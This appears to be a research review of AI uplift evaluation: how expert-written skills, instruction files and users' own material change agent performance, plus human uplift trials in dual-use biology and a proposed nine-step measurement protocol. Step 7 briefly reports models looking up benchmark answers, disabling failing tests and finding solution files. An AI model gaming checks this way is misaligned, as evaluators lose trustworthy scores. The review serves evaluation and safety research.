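Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much agents benefit from good skills. Contributors based its 87 tasks, which cover eight fields, on real professional work. They estimated that a specialist would need more than four hours for 28 of them and less than one hour for only six. Each task runs in a container (an isolated computer environment with fixed files and software), and a program checks the result.

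The agent attempts each task in two containers, which are identical except that one has a folder of expert-written skills. The task instructions never specify which skills to use. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three trials per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a context gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, but gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness. A weaker model with skills could also match a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with skills, while GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% without them.

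How much one model gained from the same skills depended heavily on the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With skills, it scored 61.2% and 53.1%. An evaluator who tested only without skills would have concluded that the two harnesses performed about equally well. The agent opened at least one skill in 74% of the OpenHands runs and 68% of the Claude Code runs, so the difference in gains must have come mostly from what happened after the agent found the skills.

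Some skills supplied details that the agents had failed to find. One task was to compare investment funds' holdings using their filings with the US financial regulator. Without a skill, every agent failed because it picked the wrong filings or misread the tables. A skill that described the database and the filing format raised the pass rate to 68.5%. Other skills probably brought out knowledge that the models already had. In a factory-scheduling task, agents without skills ignored maintenance downtime, and all failed. With a skill that set out a standard optimisation method, 55.6% of runs passed.

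The gains by field were:

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Context gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 points | 0.50 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 points | 0.31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 points | 0.27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 points | 0.21 |
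| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 points | 0.18 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 points | 0.21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 points | 0.19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 points | 0.18 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in training data. That is plausible, but each field has too few tasks to establish it. The cybersecurity gain, for example, comes entirely from two of the seven tasks. With skills, the score for detecting an intrusion rose from 0% to 81.5%, and the score for auditing a program's dependencies rose by 59.3 points. The other five tasks, taken together, did slightly worse with skills than without.

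None of the 87 tasks measures a dangerous capability. The cybersecurity tasks include repairing known flaws and setting up fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to find bugs). The science tasks are calculations and data analysis on a computer, with no laboratory work. An evaluator therefore can't add the 18.9 or 28.8 points in this table to a score on exploits or virology. The results still show that a model's score on a long technical task can depend heavily on whether the model has a written procedure for it.

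### Skills that agents write for themselves

Evaluators may want the model to write its own procedures, since that is much cheaper than hiring an expert. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents. In a first session, the agent read the task and explored the container, with instructions to write reusable skills but not to solve the task. The agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills.

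| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none, by 8.1 to 11.5 points, although expert-written skills helped them greatly. Some of the self-written skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. For a task that involved calculating a scanned object's mass, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a program that converted them. In the next session, the agent ran the program without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The expert's skill for the same task warned against this assumption.

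The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. In ten of twelve runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice cannot explain the failures among those ten runs. Gemini CLI had results for 253 of 261 planned runs, and if the other eight were counted as failures, they could account for up to 3 points of the loss. In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one container, and writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the agent needed for the task. Ten days after these runs, Li and colleagues also changed the checking program for the scanned-object task to accept the answer in millimetres as well.

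*SoK: Agentic Skills*, a survey of the field, reports that the first version of the benchmark found a much smaller loss of 1.3 points. The 2026 study *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* used a simpler test, putting model-written skills straight into the prompt so that the agents did not have to find them. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the skills gave no significant improvement, and other text of the same length did about as well. The safest reading is that a model's first attempt at a skill usually adds nothing, and that the losses of 8 to 11 points depend on how Li and colleagues ran the test.

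Further work can improve self-written skills. In *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026), models repeatedly diagnosed and revised their own skills without access to the correct answers or the checking programs. This closed 47 to 67% of the gap between self-written and human-written skills on SkillsBench. On a separate set of spreadsheet tasks, a library of 22 skills built from past attempts raised the pass rate from 16% to 52%.

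Even so, the notes a model prepares for itself do not reproduce what an expert user brings. The expert may know from experience which units a machine reports, or which standard method fails on a certain kind of sample, and the model often has no way to check. Once an expert has written a skill, anyone who obtains the folder can load it. People with little training could therefore give an agent a procedure that they could not have written themselves. None of these experiments measured how much uplift that would give them.

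### How selection affects the average

The average gain of 16.6 points partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks and skills. They asked contributors for tasks that are significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without them. They also took the skills from the top quarter for quality. The gain on an arbitrary task with an arbitrary skill is therefore probably much smaller.

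Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, took 98 public software skills, not selected for their effect, and had a model write ten coding tasks to exercise each one. Across four combinations of model and harness, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9% with the skills loaded. Four skills significantly raised the share, two significantly lowered it, and 92 had no detectable effect.

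Two of the six significant effects are convincing because they appear in all four combinations. One skill, for a library that reads a program's settings, raised performance by 17.7 points. Agents used the required library in all 40 runs with this skill, but in half of the runs without it they wrote their own replacement, which often failed the checks. Another skill, on running several operations at once in Python, lowered performance by 17.0 points. The other four effects were under 5 points, and with 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, up to about five would look significant by chance.

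This near-zero average does not refute SkillsBench. Han and colleagues tested only software engineering, where SkillsBench found one of its smallest gains, and the agents already passed three quarters of the checks without a skill. With ten tasks per skill, they could also have missed moderate effects. Their result is a better guide to what happens when a programmer installs a popular skill without checking whether it helps.

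An attacker would choose skills more carefully, so the SkillsBench conditions may be more relevant to a worst-case assessment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of skills matters. It ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks with skills that were increasingly hard to find, using a collection of about 34,000 public skills.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
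|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Expert-written, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude gained 20 points when it had the right skills and was told to use them, but only 3 points when it had to rely on what it found in the public collection. Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse with those skills than with none. An expert user who picks a procedure and tells the agent to follow it is close to the top row, while a novice who leaves the agent to search is closer to the fourth.

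Liu and colleagues argue that even the expert-written skills are unrealistically good. In one task, the agent has to identify the days on which rivers flooded at certain US monitoring stations. The three skills supplied with the task name the service that provides the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days, which together is almost the whole solution. Li and colleagues had rules against this and ran automatic checks for leaked answers, but a skill can avoid giving the answer and still fit one task far better than any other. Whether such a close fit is a flaw depends on the user, since someone who has done the same job for years may well have notes that fit it just as closely.

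Claude could also improve the skills it found. Liu and colleagues had it attempt the task, judge its own work, and rewrite the skills accordingly. This raised its score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the expert-written skills, but did not help when they were missing (38.4% before and 37.9% after). The rewriting also gave Claude an extra attempt at the task, but that alone evidently did not help without the expert-written skills.

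Cheng and colleagues found more value in public skills. For 23 tasks that came with a single expert-written skill, they searched their own collection for alternatives, excluding the original. The top-ranked alternative raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.8 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 11.6, while the expert-written skill raised them by 13.0 and 15.9. A smaller Qwen model scored 2.9 points lower with the alternative. When they reordered the top five alternatives by how many of the task's required operations each covered, the new first choice did 4 to 6 points better than the old one.

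They also repeated the main SkillsBench comparison on all 87 tasks, with three models in each of three harnesses. Expert-written skills helped in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, which supports the overall finding. Some gains differed in size from the original test. For example, GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 11.9 points here and 19.7 in the original. The newest models in any of these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones have since come out. Opus 4.8 gained less from skills than Opus 4.7 in the same harness, 8.4 points against 11.1, but one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

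### When a skill makes an agent worse

Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. The largest losses were 7.4 points each, on arranging an exam timetable and on detecting stolen data leaving a network. Each amounts to four runs out of 54, so chance could explain some of the losses. Li and colleagues read the run records and found that the skills often prescribed a correct but overly elaborate method, with no simpler alternative if it failed.

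In the repeat by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex solved the exam timetable in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact method that is easy to set up wrongly, and in one run the agent spent its time debugging the formulas. In one of the runs without skills, it had succeeded with a simple search that kept improving a rough timetable. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, switching to a simpler method in one of them when its solver stopped.

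On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, some of these reversals must be luck, but the timetable case is hard to explain that way. Evaluators who find that a procedure lowers one model's score should not assume that it would lower another model's score, or even the same model's score in a different harness.

Some losses are less serious than they look because a person could easily fix the error, as with a badly formatted answer. In one task that Han and colleagues used, the agent had to write four files into a named folder. It passed every check without the skill, but when given the skill it put the files in a folder whose name it had copied from a template, and its score fell to 12.5%. Missing or misplaced files occurred in a third of the cases where a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more.

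### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers also keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their projects. An agent usually reads the whole file at the start of every session, whatever the task. The file typically describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant, so here too the human-written text was better. Both kinds made the agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by more than 20%.

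The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but the project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. An overview mostly repeats what an agent would have learned about the project's organisation by looking through it.

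*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no effect with two agents, whether they had the whole file from the start or looked up parts of it when needed. The agents failed tasks because they could not write the code correctly, and the projects' real instruction files did not turn a near miss into a pass for either agent. The best skills in SkillsBench addressed a different problem by supplying a method or detail the agent would otherwise have missed.

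Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the project's other documentation does not cover. They also point out that all their tasks were in Python, which models know well. For a rare programming language or an unusual in-house tool, such a file might contain much more that the model doesn't know.

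## What people bring to the model in controlled trials

In experiments with skills and instruction files, researchers give the material directly to the model. In a trial with people, the participants decide what to type, paste or upload, so the result depends on their judgement as well as the model's ability. Such trials are slow and expensive, and until recently they were rare and small. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with having run one. Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. Two larger trials with novices followed in February 2026, one at a computer and one in a laboratory.

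### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most of them did a single long coding task, with or without models.

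All participants could search the web, and those with models could also use several side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The eight sets of tasks covered biology relevant to weapons, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on a coding task, where they scored 77.8% and the others 16.7%. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval belongs to an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which fits:

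0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.18

Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, or 12 percentage points. It was low in both groups partly because many questions required selecting every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the web. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the result doesn't show that a model makes a novice as capable as an expert.

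### Models that do better without the person

On several of the task sets, the models did better alone than in the hands of the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring this with a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with a model by the better of two scores, people alone or the model alone:

*S* = *A* / max(*H*, model alone)

A ratio below 1 means the combination did worse than one of its parts. The ratios below follow from the scores Zhang and colleagues give.

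| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% | 1.00 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% | 1.32 |

The first row gives the average score of several models. The last row gives the best single model's score (the average was 10.7%), and the middle two rows apparently do too.

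On these sets, the models working alone received a zero-shot prompt with the question and the possible answers. On two of the four sets, novices who had an hour or more with a model did worse than a model given only that prompt.

Zhang and colleagues coded what participants wrote about their work and found that 81% of those with models had asked directly for the answer to a key question. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. The percentages fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so the researchers probably counted some people once for each of several task sets. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A likely explanation is that participants sometimes rejected a correct answer because they could not tell it from a wrong one. Even those who said they were completely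 certain were right only about 45% of the time.

Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall, since about 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Low effort may explain more, because most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, whereas someone planning an attack would care about being right. But some participants had experience testing or prompting models, so people without it might have done even worse.

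Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, is the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But the result may also reflect participants' ability to search the web, where a few of them found questions from this set posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on the set early because of this.

### The task in which people had the key paper

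The longest task, a virology design problem, is the only one in the study for which the researchers supplied an important document. Both groups of novices got the published paper describing the central method and had up to two hours to study it before starting. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues think the paper itself is the reason. It turned a search through the literature into an exercise in reading, which people could do without help. In the notation of context gain and uplift, the uplift with the material was:

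*U*ₘ = *A*ₘ − *H*ₘ = 53.4 − 58.2 = −4.8 points

Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so *U*₀ and the missed uplift are unknown. If the paper helped people without models more than it helped people with them, missed uplift was negative, and a trial without the paper would have exaggerated what the models add for anyone who already has the paper. O'Brien and colleagues raised this objection to their own open-book test. People's scores on this task give it some support, but the evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task.

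Comparing the novices with the models alone is harder still, because the models did not get the paper. The novices with models beat the models' average, but their advantage could have come from the paper, the person or both. The missing paper may not have mattered much, since the models had web access and consistently found suitable literature. Refusals mattered more, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and each refusal counted as zero. The researchers had also left a required section out of the instructions for people, so they graded the last part of the task on seven criteria for people and ten for models.

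A fair comparison would give the same paper to models that do not refuse and grade all the results on the same criteria. Until someone runs this comparison, the task provides no good evidence that a novice adds anything to a model.

### Novices in a laboratory

None of these tasks required laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from a model carries over to practical work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials. Three of the tasks formed the core of a workflow for producing a virus.

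Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use both the web and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These low numbers make the result much less informative than it looks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

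The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no gain. The estimated probability of some gain was 85.5%.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues measured progress at 22 intermediate steps, and people with models reached 21 of them more often. A small gain is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely for the models of that summer.

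*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this result with the much larger gain in the computer study and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The trials also differed in their participants, tasks and training, but the gap is so large that the kind of work probably explains much of it.

The cloning task shows that a model can fail even when the user has the right files. Participants had the DNA sequences they needed and a spreadsheet of the laboratory's stock, which included irrelevant items. A model had to analyse the sequences and recommend the right materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones about as often, because the models often produced wrong sequences or named the wrong reagents. Better prompts or a better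 model might have helped.

Some of what a novice needs is also hard to put into a prompt. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone handle cells teaches skills that text conveys poorly. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

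The models in both trials are well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A newer trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), adds little. It tested whether novices could plan a dangerous project better with Beam, the company's new model, than with the Chinese model Kimi K3, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says that because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, it can only conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. Those limitations support only the weaker conclusion that the trial was inconclusive. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming no effect should show statistically that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

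### How often participants supplied files

The laboratory trial has the most direct evidence on uploads. Before it began, all participants had four hours of training in using models, including exercises with image tools and documents. Participants in the model group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded at least one image for analysis. Hong and colleagues could count images only in OpenAI's and Google's products, so the true share may be higher. Model use ranged from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks.

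In the cell culture task, neither the amount of text nor the number of images predicted success. The odds ratio for images was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52, so the data are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The comparison was also not randomised, and people whose cells were dying may have uploaded more pictures than people whose cells were doing well, which would hide a real benefit. Photographs are also only one kind of material. They show the model what has happened but, unlike a protocol or manual, do not supply a method or a missing fact.

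In the computer study, participants often left the models to find documents. They used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report, in 37.5% of the tasks for which they had models. Almost all participants (94%) used the models for some kind of research. Zhang and colleagues coded more than 20 kinds of behaviour but had no code for supplying a file or a worked example.

These figures are a poor guide to how often people supply material in ordinary use. The participants were paid to do unfamiliar tasks that someone else had chosen, so they had no old notebooks, past cases or in-house procedures to paste in. A working scientist has such records and a reason to use them. However, 40% of the model group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image that the researchers could count, which suggests that a few hours of training and a good reason to upload something will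 not get everyone to do it.

### Biologists writing a protocol

People with more training did not necessarily add to what a model could do alone. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no expertise in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

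| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists who had only the internet did significantly worse than those who also had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 failures per protocol as the threshold for a notable capability, and no group's average was close to that. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two failures.

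The model working alone with tools did about as well as the biologists who used it. Its five protocols fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols. With so few attempts, the difference between 4.0 and 4.3 is not meaningful, but there is no sign that a doctorate in biology improved the result. The biologists were working outside their own specialities from published sources, so they may have had little relevant material to add.

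The groups are too small for fine comparisons between models. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Differences in the schedule or the participants may have affected the results as much as the choice of model.

A second trial in the same system card shows how a user's contribution can make the model's output worse. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a biological catastrophe. No plan was both heavily improved by the model and likely to work. Several graders independently noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. A test that gives the model a well-posed question would not reveal this problem.

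### What specialists add

Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by comparing seven PhD chemists who had access to it with three who had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Across its chemical tests, Anthropic found that the more scientific expertise users had and the more effort they put into elicitation, the more capability they got from the model. The comparison group was very small, however, and the chemists worked on paper.

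The crop-disease exercise, which paired biologists with experts in using language models, gave a different impression. In the Mythos 5 version, three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better this time, but graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written each plan. The strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists did notice some things the model had not flagged, such as a trade-off between several of the proposed changes to the crop.

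The generalists may have done so well because they had an expert partner who knew how to get good work out of a model. The novices in the two large trials had to manage by themselves. Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 suggests another reason expertise matters. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Anthropic's description of the crop exercise mentions no team working without the model, so it can't be used to measure uplift. Graders estimated that the plans for the Mythos 5 exercise would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. But estimates of what people can do unaided are often wrong. Before the laboratory trial, a separate group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the participants without models would complete the core workflow, nearly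 twice the actual 6.6%.

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded independently that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. This seems to contradict the finding about chemists, but both can be true, because that finding is about what a person achieves with the model and the experts were describing the improvement. Expertise raises *A*, the result with the model, but it also raises *H*, the result without it. If it raises *H* by more, generalists will gain the most even though specialists produce the best work.

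*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from models than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That is plausible, but in the laboratory trial, previous experience of biology made no significant difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, although all the participants were close to the novice end of the range.

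### Which users a zero-shot test misjudges

A zero-shot test tends to overestimate what a novice will achieve with a model. The novices in the computer study often scored well below the models alone, and the gap is probably wider in a laboratory, where novices must also turn a correct answer into a successful experiment. Hong and colleagues chose models that performed strongly on biology tests, but could not show that the models helped people complete the workflow.

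The overestimate should shrink when a novice can hand the whole job to an agent. On written or computer-based work, the user's poor questions and mistaken doubts then affect the result less, and it moves closer to what the model can do alone. The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote unaided suggest that this had already happened for one such task by April 2026. The novice would still have to do the hands-on work.

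A zero-shot test is most likely to underestimate what specialists can do with a model. They can pose a better question than the evaluator did, reject a bad plan, and supply facts that the model lacks. Judging by the crop exercises, the test may also underestimate a generalist who has a skilled partner. The evidence for both groups is weaker than for novices because it comes from a handful of people and depends heavily on graders' judgement.

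The effect of users' own files remains largely unmeasured in human trials. None of these trials tested a specialist team with and without its own records, although a zero-shot test probably misses the most when such a team supplies its records.

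## How to measure the gain from user-supplied material

Evaluators already have most of the methods needed to compare a specialist team's results with and without its own records, but they have to gather them from several new guides. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a first draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The UK AI Security Institute summarises its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. These guides cover elicitation in general, and the International Network's guide excludes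 studies of human uplift, so evaluators have to add the steps that concern users and their files.

### A protocol in nine steps

The steps below combine the published guidance with lessons from the experiments on examples, documents and skills. Parts marked "Proposed here" are a synthesis with no single source.

1. Decide which users the test should represent. The AI Security Institute relates elicitation to malicious actors' technical ability, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Three tiers would cover most cases (proposed here): a novice with public material, a trained practitioner who also has a workplace's manuals and procedures, and an expert team with unpublished results and records of failed attempts.
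2. Register the plan before testing. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), recommend that evaluators write down their goals, design and analysis in advance and document every later change.
3. Collect the material that each tier would have (proposed here). The collectors should record where each item came from and who could realistically get it. They should not see the test tasks, or they may end up writing hints that only the test's author could have written.
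4. Divide the tasks into three separate sets. The International Network suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. Tasks that depend on the same document should stay in the same set (proposed here).
5. Vary the amount and form of the material on the tuning tasks. The amounts could run from one item to everything the user has, and the forms could include whole documents, selected passages, solved cases and written procedures (proposed here). The International Network wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
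6. Choose the best form for each tier, then run every held-out task with and without it, as SkillsBench did with its paired containers. Both conditions need the same tools, time and number of tokens (proposed here), because a longer run can raise the score by itself.
7. Screen for leaked answers and shortcuts. The International Network's examples include models that look up benchmark answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files in the test environment. Evaluators should also search the added material for the answers (proposed here).
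8. Where the material helps the model a great deal, repeat the comparison with people, some of whom have the model and some of whom do not (proposed here, following the advice of Vaccaro and colleagues on uplift).
9. Publish every result, including the forms of material that did nothing or lowered the score. Researchers at the AI Security Institute already share negative results with each other to avoid duplicated work. Outsiders need them too, since they cannot otherwise tell how many versions an evaluator tried.

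The fifth and sixth steps allow different models to receive different prompts, so evaluators who leave out user material to keep their results comparable may object to them. According to the International Network, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but the prompts can differ when the purpose is to find out what each model can do. A model's results on a prompt that suits it badly are little evidence of what it could do with a better one. Evaluators can also run a standard version alongside the tailored ones to keep the comparison with older models.

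The fifth step takes a lot of work because the number, choice and order of the items all affect the score. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, varied all three together. In each trial they drew 20 examples at random, arranged them in 20 different orders, and measured accuracy after adding each one. They ran five trials for each of eight models on each of eight language tasks.

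On average, accuracy rose over the first eight examples and then levelled off. But for individual orderings, it rose and fell erratically all the way to 20 examples, and the best score could come with any number of examples. A single example could greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on which example it was. An evaluator who tries one set of solved cases in one order has learned little about the effect of solved cases in general. The largest of these models had only 13 billion parameters, and all are now old, so current models may be steadier. An evaluator can check this with a few extra runs on the tuning tasks.

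### An invented example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 100 held-out tasks, each of which the model attempts once without a practitioner's files and once with them. (By the International Network's rule of thumb, that would take a collection of 330 to 500 tasks in all.) The numbers are invented:

| | Succeeds with material | Fails with material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without material | 25 | 5 | 30 |
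| Fails without material | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The material turns 30 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures, so the success rate rises from 30% to 55%. The context gain is 25 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 25/70, or 36%.

The standard error measures how much that gain would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the change on each task. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 for a task that the material rescues, −1 for one that it spoils, and 0 where the result stays the same. With *n* tasks and an average change of *G*:

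SE = √[ Σ(*d*ᵢ − *G*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

= √[ 28.75 / (100 × 99) ] ≈ 0.054

The standard error is about 5.4 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 14 to 36 points. If the evaluator treated the two success rates as results from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be about 6.8 points, and reducing it to 5.4 would take almost 60% more tasks. Pairing the results by task helps because a task that is hard without the material tends to be hard with it, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty.

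Holding tasks back for tuning makes the final estimate less precise. If the evaluator had only 100 tasks and kept 25 for the final test, the same pattern of results would have a standard error of about 11 points. The interval would run from about 4 to 46, which is hardly precise enough for a decision about safeguards. The International Network notes that its percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with few tasks could reasonably tune on fewer of them and try fewer versions.

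The evaluator should publish all four inner cells of the table as well as the gain, because a gain of 25 points could also come from 45 rescued tasks and 20 spoiled ones, and that material would be much less dependable. Someone who can check the results could attempt each task with and without the material and keep whichever attempt worked. In the table's example, that person would solve 60 tasks, compared with 55 when always using the material, although part of that advantage comes from having two tries.

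### Luck, repeated runs and related tasks

A model often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next, so 35 changed results are unremarkable in themselves. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 100 tasks, two runs under identical conditions will disagree on about a third of them, with roughly 17 changes in each direction. The evidence for a real effect is that 30 results changed in one direction and only 5 in the other.

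Repeated runs reduce this noise. In Miller's illustration, which uses the same even spread of difficulty, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and further answers can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions reduces it.

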